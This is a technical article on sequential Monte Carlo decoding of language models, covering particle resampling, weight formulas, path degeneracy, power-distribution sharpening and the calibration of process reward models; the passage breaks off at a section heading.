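# Particle degeneracy and premature commitment in sequential Monte Carlo decoding of language models

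## How sequential Monte Carlo decoding works and where it collapses

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) decoding improves a language model's output without retraining the model. A program grows N partial texts in parallel, scoring them as they grow, copying those with high scores and deleting those with low scores, until all the texts are finished. People use it to make a model obey a constraint, such as writing valid code, and to raise the share of correct answers on mathematics and programming problems. Its typical fault is that the N finished texts are often variations on one or two openings that the program selected based on little information.

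Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) was used to track moving targets before it was used to decode language models. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, tracked a target from noisy bearings with a set of random guesses at its position and speed. At each time step they moved every guess forward with a model of the motion plus random noise, weighted it by how well it fitted the latest bearing, and drew a new set from these guesses with probability proportional to their weights. Statisticians now call the guesses particles and the procedure a particle filter. Cappé, Godsill and Moulines write that modern SMC is commonly agreed to start with this paper, though Johansen (2024), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, points to a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea and to Pierre Del Moral's technical reports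 of 1992 and 1993.

Thirty years later, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied the procedure to large language models to constrain their output (*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, 2023). Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues then learned the scores by training neural networks to judge unfinished texts (*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2024). For mathematical reasoning, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues took the scores from graders that other researchers had already trained (*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, 2025).

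### The distribution to sample from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete text x is therefore a product over its tokens:

π_ref(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

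The base model is the language model before any steering, and π_ref is its distribution over complete texts. A prefix is the unfinished text generated so far, excluding the prompt.

Steering starts from a reward r(x), a non-negative number for each complete text. On a mathematics problem r(x) can simply be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It can also come from a model of human preferences or, when testers want to provoke bad behaviour, from a classifier that detects it. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, state the goal as drawing from the tilted distribution

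π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) r(x)

The sign ∝ omits a division by Z, the sum of π_ref(y) r(y) over every complete text y. This division happens once, over whole texts. With a reward of 0 or 1, π* is the base model's distribution restricted to correct solutions, so two correct solutions keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose the base model opens a problem by factoring in 80% of its attempts and by substituting a variable in the other 20%. Suppose also that 10% of the factoring attempts and 60% of the substitution attempts end correctly. Then Z = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Under the tilted distribution, factoring opens 0.08/0.20 = 40% of texts, and substitution opens 60%, up from 20%.

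A sampler needs the 10% and the 60% in advance to draw even the first line at these rates. Each is a sum over all the ways the base model might finish the text, and every further token multiplies the number of endings by the size of the vocabulary, which is in the tens of thousands. No program can compute that sum for a text of realistic length. A simple alternative is to generate complete texts and discard the failures. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes 1/Z attempts per accepted text on average, which is five in the example and a thousand for a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries.

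Checking each token as it is generated takes less computation but fails in a different way. Lew and colleagues had a model continue "The Fed says" under the rule that no word may exceed five letters. A decoder that banned only tokens that broke the rule produced "a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token up to that point was allowed, but "mortg" already has five letters, so the decoder could not finish the word without breaking the rule.

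### What the intermediate score estimates

The 10% and 60% in the example are values of the value function V*, the expected final reward of a prefix if the base model finishes it. V* is all that a sampler lacks. Golowich and colleagues write the tilted distribution's probability for the next step as

π*(next step | prefix) = π_ref(next step | prefix) · V*(longer prefix) / V*(prefix)

If the exact V* were known, one text would be enough, because a text generated at these rates would be an exact draw from π*. SMC keeps N texts because real decoders have only an estimate of V*.

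Two research traditions supply such estimates under different names. In the statistical literature, a twist is a function of a prefix that multiplies the base model's probability to give an intermediate target, the distribution that the prefixes are meant to follow at that step. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal twist for a reward tilt equals V* up to a constant at each step, which cancels when the program normalises the weights. In the literature on mathematical reasoning, a process reward model (PRM) is trained to score unfinished solutions, with labels from human annotators or from sampled completions. Users often read its output as the chance of a correct ending. For a reward of 0 or 1 that chance is V*, so Golowich and colleagues treat a PRM as an approximate value function and analyse it with the mathematics of twists.

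Some decoders use neither and score a prefix by the base model's confidence in it. The term intermediate score covers all of these. How far each score is from V*, particularly in the first few lines of a solution, has to be measured.

### One cycle

A particle is one of the N prefixes, with a weight. All N start from the prompt with equal weights. The decoder then repeats three operations at each step, where a step may be one token, a block of tokens or a line of reasoning.

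1. Extend. The base model adds one step to every particle, with fresh random draws for each.
2. Weight. The program scores each longer prefix and multiplies the particle's weight by the new score divided by the old one. (If some other model proposed the tokens, it also multiplies by the ratio of the base model's probability to the proposer's.)
3. Resample. The program draws N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. A heavy particle may be drawn several times and a light one never. The new particles all start again with weight 1/N.

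In the factoring example with exact scores, the first cycle gives the right proportions. The prompt has V* = 0.2, so a factoring prefix gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and a substitution prefix gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Out of 100 particles, about 80 open with factoring and have a total weight of 40, and about 20 open with substitution and have a total weight of 60.

Many decoders skip the third operation, resampling, at most steps. The decoder in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, resamples only when the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread across particles, falls below a threshold. A resampling event is a step at which particles are copied or deleted.

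Over a whole text with no resampling, the ratios in the second operation multiply together and each intermediate score cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is r(x) divided by the score of the bare prompt, and that score is the same for every particle. A bad intermediate score therefore affects the result only through resampling, where it helps decide which prefixes reach the end. With enough particles this effect fades and the weighted population approaches π*, provided that no prefix that could still lead to a reward ever scores zero. The effect matters a great deal with the 8, 16 or 32 particles that people can usually run.

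Copies share a prefix, so the program can store the model's computations for it and reuse them. Puri and colleagues note that with such a cache, generation takes about as much computation as writing N complete answers separately.

The natural alternative to SMC is best-of-N, which draws N complete texts independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so scores cannot guide generation. Beam search prunes during generation, but it keeps the top-ranked prefixes deterministically, as though the scores were exact. SMC samples prefixes in proportion to their weights, so lower-ranked ones can survive.

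### One resampling event with eight particles

Suppose N = 8, all eight prefixes differ, and the normalised weights after some step are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The simplest scheme, multinomial resampling, makes eight independent draws from these weights. A particle with weight w receives 8w copies on average, and the probability that all eight draws miss it and it disappears is (1 − w)⁸.

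| Weight | Expected copies | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.05 (three particles) | 0.4 each | 66% each |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 85% |

The expected number of distinct prefixes after resampling is the sum of the prefixes' survival probabilities, Σ(1 − (1 − wᵢ)ᴺ), which is 3.77 here. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general form of this formula. The program still holds eight particles, but on average about half of them are copies of the heaviest prefix, and only 1.4 of the five lightest prefixes survive.

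The population has one problem before resampling and another after it. The first is weight degeneracy, in which a few particles hold almost all the weight. The example is a mild case, with three particles holding 80%. Without resampling, the degeneracy would get worse, because each step multiplies the existing weights. If the next step multiplied each particle's weight by the same factor as this one did, the heaviest particle's share would rise from 50% to 81%, and to 93% after another such step. The decoder would then be using seven eighths of its computation on texts that together held only 7% of the weight. Resampling prevents this by resetting every weight to 1/8.

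Resampling causes path degeneracy, in which the surviving particles descend from a few early prefixes, whatever their weights. The term is standard in statistics, and *Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lindsten, 2025) devotes a lecture to it. Path degeneracy can be tracked by counting lineages, where a lineage is all current particles that descend from one founding particle. Suppose the resampling event above leaves lineages of four, two, one and one particles, and all eight particles have identical scores at the next event. Multinomial resampling still draws eight particles at random, which reduces the expected number of surviving lineages from 4 to 3.2. If the program resamples often enough, chance alone therefore produces path degeneracy, even without errors in the scores.

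Measured losses can be much greater than in this example. Ahmadi and colleagues counted surviving lineages in an existing decoder that runs 16 particles with multinomial resampling on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Of the 16 lineages, 5.2 survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with Dream-7B. Both models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions block by block instead of writing strictly from left to right, but the resampling step is the one described here.

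### Why a deleted prefix does not come back

Once a prefix is lost, the cycle cannot restore it, because resampling only copies the particles that remain and extension only appends tokens to them. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, stress that the copies of a heavy particle all share its prefix and begin to differ only with the tokens drawn afterwards. For example, four copies of a solution that starts by factoring can end differently, but they all keep the factoring step. One of them may still reach the answer that a deleted solution starting with substitution would have reached, but it has to do so by continuing from the factoring step.

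Gordon and colleagues warned that if the target's motion contained no random noise, all N samples might rapidly collapse to a single value, and they added a small random jitter to the resampled positions to keep them apart. Collapse also does less harm in tracking, because a tracker is mostly used to estimate where the target is now and can discard the paths its particles took. But a decoder returns the whole path, including the tokens it fixed in the first line, and the basic cycle has no operation that jitters those tokens.

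Because deletion is permanent, its timing matters. Premature commitment means deleting prefixes that could still have ended well, based on scores that did not yet justify deleting them. Suppose the eight weights come from the first step after the prompt and the scores equal V*. Then the prefix with weight 0.5 is ten times as likely to end correctly as one with weight 0.05, and dropping the lighter one is a reasonable use of a small population, even if that particular text would have come out right. Now suppose instead that all eight openings were about equally promising and the scorer gave them different weights because of one uninformative line. The program deletes the same prefixes with the same probabilities, but it gains nothing by discarding half of the openings. The weights are identical in both cases, so they are not enough to identify premature commitment.

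Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the closest published account in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They attribute the problem to process reward models that give overconfident scores to early steps. Ahmadi and colleagues argue in their work on power sampling that weights based on the base model's probabilities can also be misleading, because a prefix with sound reasoning can get a low weight if its wording is improbable.

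A run can also fail without losing any prefixes. If a program multiplies the process rewards of all the steps together and never divides out the earlier ones, the final weight is no longer proportional to r(x), and the finished texts follow a distribution other than π*. Adding particles slows the loss of lineages but doesn't correct this error, because a larger population only reproduces the wrong distribution more accurately.

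## Work out which distribution the weights aim at

If a decoder had so many particles that chance no longer mattered, prefixes would survive each resampling event in exact proportion to their weights. The finished texts would then follow the distribution that the weight formula targets, which you can derive on paper before running the program.

Two formulas for the weights are in common use. The ratio rule, which the cycle in the previous section follows, divides the new score by the old one, while the product rule uses the new score undivided. This choice can change the odds between two prefixes from 1.5 to 58.

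### The ratio rule

V̂(x_h) is the intermediate score of a prefix x_h after h steps, and x_0 is the prompt alone. Golowich and colleagues define the ratio rule with the condition that a complete text's score equals its reward, V̂(x_H) = r(x_H).

The earlier scores cancel over a run without resampling, as the previous section showed, and they also cancel when the program resamples at every step. Suppose that after the event at step h − 1 the prefixes follow π_ref(x_{h−1}) · V̂(x_{h−1}), up to a constant. The next cycle changes this in two stages:

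- Extension multiplies by the base model's probability for the new step, which gives π_ref(x_h) · V̂(x_{h−1}).
- Weighting multiplies by V̂(x_h) / V̂(x_{h−1}). The old score cancels, and resampling leaves π_ref(x_h) · V̂(x_h).

The assumption holds at the prompt, where all particles are identical, so it holds at every later step. At the last step V̂ is the reward, so the finished texts follow the tilted distribution π_ref(x) · r(x).

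The division is necessary because resampling turns weights into numbers of copies. Afterward, a prefix with twice the score has twice as many copies, so the population already reflects the old score. The next weight should contain only what the latest step changed.

This derivation needs the last weight, r(x_H) / V̂(x_{H−1}). A program that extends its particles to the end and then picks one at random, without applying that weight, aims at π_ref(x) · V̂(x_{H−1}) instead. On a new mathematics problem the program also can't look up whether the answer is correct, so in practice r is a grader's score for the finished text. (The formula does nothing about a grader that is wrong, which is a separate problem.)

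Any positive function of the score cancels in the same way, as long as the last step uses the reward itself. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) weight each step by √(V̂(x_h) / V̂(x_{h−1})), because they prove that a square-root twist minimizes the variance of the next weight when the base model extends the particles. The square root weakens the tilt toward high-scoring prefixes at intermediate steps, and the final weight supplies the rest. The target stays π_ref(x) · r(x), since a reward of 0 or 1 is its own square root.

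### The product rule

Now leave out the division. After the first event the prefixes follow π_ref(x_1) · V̂(x_1). Extension gives π_ref(x_2) · V̂(x_1), and weighting by the fresh score gives π_ref(x_2) · V̂(x_1) · V̂(x_2). Nothing cancels, so after H events the finished texts follow

π_ref(x) · V̂(x_1) · V̂(x_2) · … · V̂(x_H)

For example, two prefixes that the base model writes equally often might score 0.6 and 0.4 at the first step and keep those scores through ten resampling events. Under the ratio rule, the first event sets the odds between them to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every later weight is 1 for both, so the higher-scoring prefix ends with 60% of the pair's copies. Under the product rule, every event multiplies the odds by 1.5. After ten events the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the higher-scoring prefix has 98% of the copies, even though the scores have added no information since the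 first step.

Many programs pass the scores through a softmax, which makes the weight proportional to exp(score). One event then multiplies the odds by exp(0.6 − 0.4) = 1.22, and ten events multiply them by e², about 7.4. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a single event can't multiply any odds by more than e, about 2.7. The effect still compounds, though more slowly, and a hundred events would multiply the same pair's odds by e²⁰, nearly half a billion.

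In the factoring example from the previous section, the product rule quickly distorts the shares even though the scores are exact. After the first event, 40% of the particles begin with factoring, which is the right share. Suppose the next two lines are routine, so V* stays at 0.1 for those particles and 0.6 for the rest. The ratio rule keeps the factoring share at 40%, while the product rule reduces it to 10% after the first line and 1.8% after the second.

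The strength of the tilt therefore depends on how many steps a solution has. A program that splits the same solution into twenty short lines instead of ten long ones squares the odds, even if every score is the same. Raising the score to a power k before taking the ratio can strengthen the tilt without this side effect. The scores still cancel, so the target is π_ref(x) · r(x)ᵏ regardless of the number of steps. Choosing k = 10 also gives odds of 58 in the example.

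### A resampling trigger can change the target

A threshold on the effective sample size (ESS), often N/2, can change the target distribution, depending on what the program does with the weights between resampling events.

Under the ratio rule, the resampling threshold does not affect the target. Zhao and colleagues note that the weight at a resampling event is the product of all the ratios since the previous event. That product equals the current score divided by the score at the previous event, so the target at each step is the same whether or not resampling happened earlier. Multiplying fresh scores together between events also gives a fixed target, but that target is the product of all H scores.

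If a program overwrites the weight with the new score at every step, its target depends on when the resampling trigger fires. The next step erases each score unless the trigger fires first, in which case resampling turns the score into copies and its effect on the population is permanent. The target is then π_ref multiplied by the scores at the steps where the trigger happened to fire. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, three firings give odds of 3.4 and ten give 58.

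How often the program resamples can depend on particles unrelated to the two prefixes being compared. Suppose half the particles score 0.6 and the other half 0.4. The ESS is then 96% of N, well above a threshold of N/2. If, at some step, half of the particles reach dead ends and score almost zero while the rest remain evenly split between 0.6 and 0.4, the ESS falls to 48% of N and the program resamples. This correctly removes the dead ends, but it also multiplies the odds between the two surviving prefixes by 1.5. If this happens four times in one run and once in another, the two runs target different distributions for the same prompt.

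The fix requires storing one number per particle, the prefix's score at the last resampling event. The program divides by that score at every later step until the next event.

### Which rule published decoders use

The learned twists of Zhao and colleagues and the algorithm that Golowich and colleagues analyse follow the ratio rule. Feng and colleagues also follow it, with their square root. Most particle filters for mathematical reasoning that use ready-made process reward models do not follow it.

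Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette* (the later title of their paper on inference-time scaling), attach an imaginary observation, "accepted" or "not accepted", to each step, and the PRM supplies the probability of acceptance. Their stated target is the posterior given that every step is accepted, which is proportional to π_ref times the product of all the step scores and gives odds of 58 in the example. Their pseudocode instead scores the whole prefix at each step, applies a softmax and resamples, which gives odds of 7.4. Their text also describes applying the softmax to a running product of step scores. Implemented literally, this gives odds of only 2.3, because the running products shrink towards zero and the softmax turns them into nearly equal weights. Someone who reimplements the method could therefore end up with any of three distributions, depending on which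 passage they follow.

Giannone and colleagues inherit the product posterior and the softmax. They introduce the PRM score as an approximate probability that a step is acceptable, which implies a weight equal to the score, but then treat it as an unnormalised log-likelihood, which implies a weight equal to its exponential. Their experiments allow up to 300 steps, so small but persistent differences in scores can compound. This would happen even with well-calibrated scores, so the formula could cause some of the early collapse that they attribute to overconfident PRMs. Their histograms do show that the PRM overrates partial solutions, so both may contribute.

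In their work on lineages, Ahmadi and colleagues use two kinds of weight. When the diffusion model's own confidence guides the search, the program multiplies the confidences of newly written tokens into the weight, so each token counts once and the target is fixed. When an external PRM guides the search, the program recomputes the weight at each block boundary as p/(1 − p), where p is the mean step score of the prefix, and resamples only if the ESS is below N/2. They state that the PRM weights have a different target and treat the PRM runs as a robustness check.

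They don't say which distribution the rebuilt weights target, but the argument about triggers applies directly. With multinomial resampling, each firing of the trigger multiplies the odds between a prefix with p = 0.6 and one with p = 0.4 by 1.5/0.667 = 2.25. Their texts have eight blocks, so the total factor could be anywhere from 1 to about 657, depending on the number of firings. They also clamp p between 0.001 and 0.999, so a single firing can change the odds between two extreme prefixes by a factor of almost a million.

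The comparison between resamplers in those PRM runs needs care for the same reason. Multinomial resampling turns the entire weight into copies. The proposed alternative, based on a resampler called Chopthin, turns part of it into copies and leaves the rest as unequal weights, which are overwritten at the next boundary. The two therefore aim at different distributions, even if the trigger fires equally often. The differences in accuracy were small (55.0% against 53.8% on the MATH-500 problems with LLaDA-1.5, and 48.2% against 49.2% with Dream-7B) and can't be attributed to surviving lineages alone.

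The table applies each formula to the pair with constant scores of 0.6 and 0.4. For the ratio rules, it assumes that the final rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4.

| Decoder | Weight at a resampling event | Odds after ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues; Golowich and colleagues | new score / old score | 1.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | square root of that ratio, with the full reward at the end | 1.5 |
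| Puri and colleagues, pseudocode; Giannone and colleagues, standard filter | exp(score) | 7.4 |
| The product posterior in both of those papers | score | 58 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, PRM with multinomial resampling | score / (1 − score) | 2.25 to the power of the number of firings |

### When multiplying scores is right

The product rule is correct in the field it came from. In the tracking problem of Gordon and colleagues, each bearing is a new measurement with independent error. If ten bearings each favour one position by 1.5 to 1, together they favour it by about 58 to 1, and a tracker that divided out the earlier bearings would discard information.

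The same reasoning works for text if each score covers only the newest step. Suppose the score for step h is the probability that the step is valid, given that all earlier steps were valid. By the chain rule, the product of these scores is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Puri and colleagues' posterior makes sense under this reading, and dividing by the previous step's score would remove that score from the product for no reason.

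A value function, by contrast, estimates whether the finished solution will be correct. V̂(x_3) and V̂(x_4) both estimate this, and the later estimate already takes account of the first three steps, so multiplying them counts the evidence from those steps twice. If the ten scores were noisy measurements of the same value, averaging them could reduce the noise, but multiplying them raises their common part to the tenth power.

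Feng and colleagues define step correctness as 1 if a prefix can still lead to a correct solution and 0 if it can't. The product of these values is 1 exactly when the final answer is correct, so multiplying them introduces no bias. They show that if the process reward is instead the chance of success from each prefix, the product is a biased estimate of final correctness.

Their experiments agree with this. They used scores from several graders to weight votes among finished solutions on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, with two 7-billion-parameter generators. When the grader estimated values, the product of the step scores did badly in every setting, and the score of the last step did better. When the grader had learned step correctness from human labels, the product did about as well as the alternatives. They explain the first result by length. Values lie between 0 and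 1, so each extra step shrinks the product, and the vote favours short solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.9 give 0.35, while twenty give 0.12.

That experiment tested voting. The closest comparison for resampling is another of their experiments, which used the predicted step correctness directly as the weight on MATH500 with the generator Llemma-7B. This did not improve on ordinary decoding, whereas weights from value ratios did. The two versions used different graders as well as different formulas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the division. It does show a limit of the case for products. Step correctness scores a prefix that the base model completes correctly 90% of the time and one that it completes correctly 1% of the time alike, because success is possible from both. Multiplying these scores therefore gives the right final target but guides resampling poorly at the intermediate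 steps.

The undivided softmax can still produce good answers. With a budget of 64 solutions and the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Puri and colleagues solved 59.6% of MATH500, compared with 46.6% for best-of-N and 52.8% for a parallel form of beam search. A user who wants one correct answer may not mind a tilt that is too strong, provided that the grader is good. But the result doesn't favour the product rule over the ratio rule, because their ablation compares four ways of turning step scores into a prefix score, and none divides by the previous score. The strong tilt also weakens their argument for sampling. They argue that sampling relies on an imperfect grader only up to a point, while search maximises the grader's score, but a sampler that gives 98% of its particles to a prefix with a score of 0.6 behaves much like a search.

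To test which rule suits a grader, we can append a line that adds nothing, such as a restatement of the previous line, to every prefix and score the results. The new weights should be nearly equal, because the added line makes no particle better or worse. A grader of individual steps scores the added line near 1 after every prefix, so multiplying by the score passes the test. A value estimate might stay at 0.6 for one prefix and 0.4 for another, so the weights are equal only if we divide each new score by the previous one.

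### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

The same question about the target arises when there is no grader at all. Some decoders try to improve reasoning by making the base model's likely texts even more likely, which people call sharpening. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, take as their target the power distribution

π_α(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^α, with α > 1

The program raises the probability of each complete text to the power α and normalises once, over all texts. The result is a tilted distribution in the sense used so far, with the reward r(x) = π_ref(x)^(α−1). It is of interest because of a claim that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model on texts that were already likely. If so, a sampler might get a similar effect without training.

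Lowering the temperature is an easier way to sharpen the distribution. The decoder raises each next-token probability to the power α, divides by the sum over the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1, and draws a token. This does not give the power distribution, because the decoder divides at every token and the divisor depends on the prefix.

Suppose α = 2 and a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A can be followed by ten equally likely endings, and B by only one. The base model therefore writes each A text with probability 0.06 and the B text with probability 0.4.

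Token-level sharpening squares each token's probability, which gives 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for the other token, so it picks A with probability 0.36/0.52 = 69%. Whole-text sharpening squares the probability of each complete text. The ten texts that start with A get 0.06² = 0.0036 each, or 0.036 in total, and the one text that starts with the other token gets 0.4² = 0.16, so it picks A with probability 0.036/0.196 = 18%.

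| | Base model | Token-level sharpening | Whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all ten endings | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| Each ending of A | 6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| B | 40% | 31% | 82% |

The two methods move A's probability in opposite directions. A looks better at the first token, but every text that begins with A is much less likely than the B text. The token-level method doesn't account for this because it works on one token at a time.

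Whole-text sharpening lowers the total probability of the ten A texts from 60% to 18%, which is an improvement if they are ten different mistakes but not if they are ten wordings of the same correct answer. In the second case, the answer loses probability only because it can be phrased in many ways. The power distribution favours likely individual texts, and an answer's probability is often spread over many texts.

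Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that the whole-text target is useful on standard benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B and α = 4, ordinary sampling solved 49.8% of MATH500, token-level sharpening 62.8%, and their particle method 71.5%. The particle method draws its output at random according to the final weights, without using a grader. Another sampler for the same target, which repeatedly rewrites a finished text, reached 70.6% but took 28 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the particle method took 1.6 times as long. The similar scores of these two very different algorithms are some evidence that the gain over token-level sharpening comes from the target itself.

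### The weight that local renormalisation leaves out

SMC can still use token-level sharpening to propose tokens if the weights correct for the divisions. The divisor, S(prefix), is the sum of p(v | prefix)^α over all possible next tokens v. The decoder draws token v with probability p(v | prefix)^α / S(prefix), but the corresponding factor in the power distribution is p(v | prefix)^α. The program therefore multiplies the particle's weight by S(prefix) at every step.

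For α = 2, S is the probability that two independent draws of the next token agree. It is near 1 where the model is confident and small where many continuations are plausible. In the example:

- At the first token, S = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for every particle, so all the weights stay equal.
- At the second token, S = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after A and S = 1 after B.

The weighted shares are then 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.069 for A and 0.31 × 1 = 0.31 for B. A's share is 0.069/(0.069 + 0.31) = 18%, as it should be. But the correction comes one token after the choice it corrects, and in a real solution the model's uncertainty may not show until many lines later.

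Zhao and colleagues give the same correction for any twist ψ. If the program draws the next token in proportion to p(v | prefix) · ψ(prefix + v), the weight is

Σ_v p(v | prefix) · ψ(prefix + v) / ψ(prefix)

For the exact value function, the sum in the numerator equals V*(prefix), because a prefix's expected reward is the average over its possible next tokens. The weight is then always 1, and local renormalisation causes no distortion. With an approximate twist, the weights differ from 1, and a decoder that omits them samples from a distribution other than the target.

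Hard constraints are the most familiar case. A decoder that bans forbidden tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 also renormalises locally. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, and the rule allows both. After A, the rule forbids tokens that hold 90% of the next-token probability, and after B it forbids nothing. Banning tokens leaves A at 60%, but the base model restricted to texts that obey the rule gives A only 0.06/0.46 = 13%. The weight that corrects this is the share of probability that the rule allowed at each step, which is 0.1 after A and 1 after B.

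Even correct weights cannot recover B if no particle begins with it. With token-level sharpening as the proposal, each of N particles begins with A with probability 0.69, so the probability that none begins with B is 0.69ᴺ. In such a run, the program computes S = 0.1 for every particle, normalises, and always returns a text that begins with A. The table gives this probability and the average share of A when the program draws its output according to the final weights.

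| N | Chance that no particle begins with B | Average share of A in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 35% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 18% |

Unlike the product rule's error, this one shrinks as the population grows, because the formula aims at 18%.

Azizi and colleagues prove that token-level sharpening with the same α is the best proposal among those that look only at the prefix, in the sense that the weight at each step doesn't depend on which token the program draws. (They also raise the exponent gradually during a run, which leaves the final target unchanged.) The proof covers only the variance of one step's weight, and the A/B example shows that a proposal can be best by that measure and still do worse at later steps. If the program drew its first token from the unsharpened base model and weighted it accordingly, all eight particles would begin with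 A in 1.7% of runs instead of 5.3%. The first weights would be less even, but more particles would begin with B, which matters later. In the runs that lose B, the weights are all equal, so the ESS is still eight out of eight.

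## Test the intermediate scores before resampling on them

Even under the ratio rule, resampling on a bad intermediate score can delete good prefixes from a small population. A later score that corrects the error can only reweight the prefixes that are left.

### One wrong score with eight particles

Suppose four of eight particles share a prefix P and the other four share a prefix Q. All eight have equal weights and equal previous scores. The base model finishes P correctly 30% of the time and Q 25% of the time, but a PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The program then uses multinomial resampling.

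With the true values, each of the eight draws picks Q with probability 0.25/0.55 = 45%, and all eight miss it with probability 0.545⁸ = 0.008. With the PRM's scores, each draw picks Q with probability 0.3/1.2 = 25%, and all eight miss it with probability 0.75⁸ = 0.10. This makes losing Q more than twelve times as likely, even though Q is almost as good as its rival.

If the next score is exact, the ratio rule gives each copy of P a weight of 0.30/0.9 = 0.33 and each copy of Q a weight of 0.25/0.3 = 0.83. In an unlimited population, this corrects Q's share from 25% to 45%. With eight particles, Q's share averages 42% over many runs, but single runs vary widely. Q's share is 26% in a run with one surviving copy of Q, 60% in a run with three, and 0% in a run with none.

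Zhao and colleagues show that SMC's estimate of Z, the base model's expected reward, is unbiased for any choice of intermediate twists. That result is also about an average over runs, so it doesn't help someone who runs the decoder once per problem. In the example, Z is 0.275. The runs that lost Q estimate 0.20 on average, and the runs that kept many copies of Q overestimate Z by enough to bring the overall average to 0.275.

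The correction also needs at least one copy of Q to continue into a correct text. If the particles run to the end without further resampling, 60% of runs contain no correct text that begins with Q, compared with 38% under the true values.

### Exaggerated differences and inflated scores

A convenient model of an overconfident score is

V̂(x_h) = c · V*(x_h)ᵏ, with k > 1

The constant c is the same for all prefixes at a given step, so it cancels when the program normalises the weights, but the power k doesn't. The true odds between P and Q are 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and the PRM's odds are 0.9/0.3 = 3, which is about 1.2⁶. For resampling, the PRM in the example therefore behaves like V* raised to the sixth power. The table shows what other powers do to the same eight particles.

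| Power k | Odds of P against Q | Chance that Q disappears in one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 12 | 8.9 | 43% |
| 20 | 38 | 81% |

At k = 20, the program nearly always keeps only the better prefix, as a greedy search would. The weight formula is still right, so this error shrinks as the number of particles grows, unlike the product rule's over-tilting. With sixteen particles on each prefix and k = 6, Q disappears in only about one run in ten thousand.

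People use "overconfident" for both inflated scores and exaggerated differences between scores, but the two have different effects. A PRM that scored P at 0.60 and Q at 0.50 would overstate both success rates by a factor of two, but the odds would still be 1.2, so the ratio rule would resample correctly. (Decoders that pass scores through a softmax are instead unaffected by adding the same amount to every score.) To predict premature commitment, we need to know how the scores of competing prefixes compare, which most published measurements don't report.

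### What measurements of process reward models show

Giannone and colleagues cut solutions to 128 MATH500 problems at 1,000 tokens and plotted histograms of the PRM's scores for these partial solutions and of the estimated probability that the full solution would be correct. The scores were generally higher than the probabilities. When they repeated the comparison with a weaker PRM, based on Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen2.5-Math, the overconfidence was worse.

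Separate histograms show that the scores are inflated, but not which score goes with which success probability. A PRM could score every prefix too high and still rank them perfectly. A single cut at 1,000 tokens also can't show that early scores are worse than late ones, which is the part of their explanation that matters most for premature commitment. A decoder that scores every 64 tokens would have had fifteen chances to resample by then.

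Errors on individual prefixes are more informative. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) subtracted the measured success rate from the score of each prefix for two PRMs, using problems from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American school competition. The PRMs tended to overestimate success, more so for weaker base models and harder problems. Some histograms of the errors had a visible peak near 1.0, where the PRM had scored a prefix close to 1 although the base model almost never finished it correctly.

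That peak's effect on resampling depends on which problems produce it. If the base model can't solve a problem from any opening, every prefix has an error near 1.0 and the program loses nothing by deleting some of them. If a problem has some openings that often succeed, a prefix that can't succeed but scores 0.95 takes particles away from them. Pooling all problems in one histogram mixes these cases.

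Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search need only the order of the scores, so any distortion that preserves the order is harmless. In SMC, however, the number of copies each particle gets depends on the ratios between scores, so such a distortion can change which particles survive. For example, raising every score to the sixth power preserves the order but changes a ratio of 1.2 to about 3.

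### Where the errors come from

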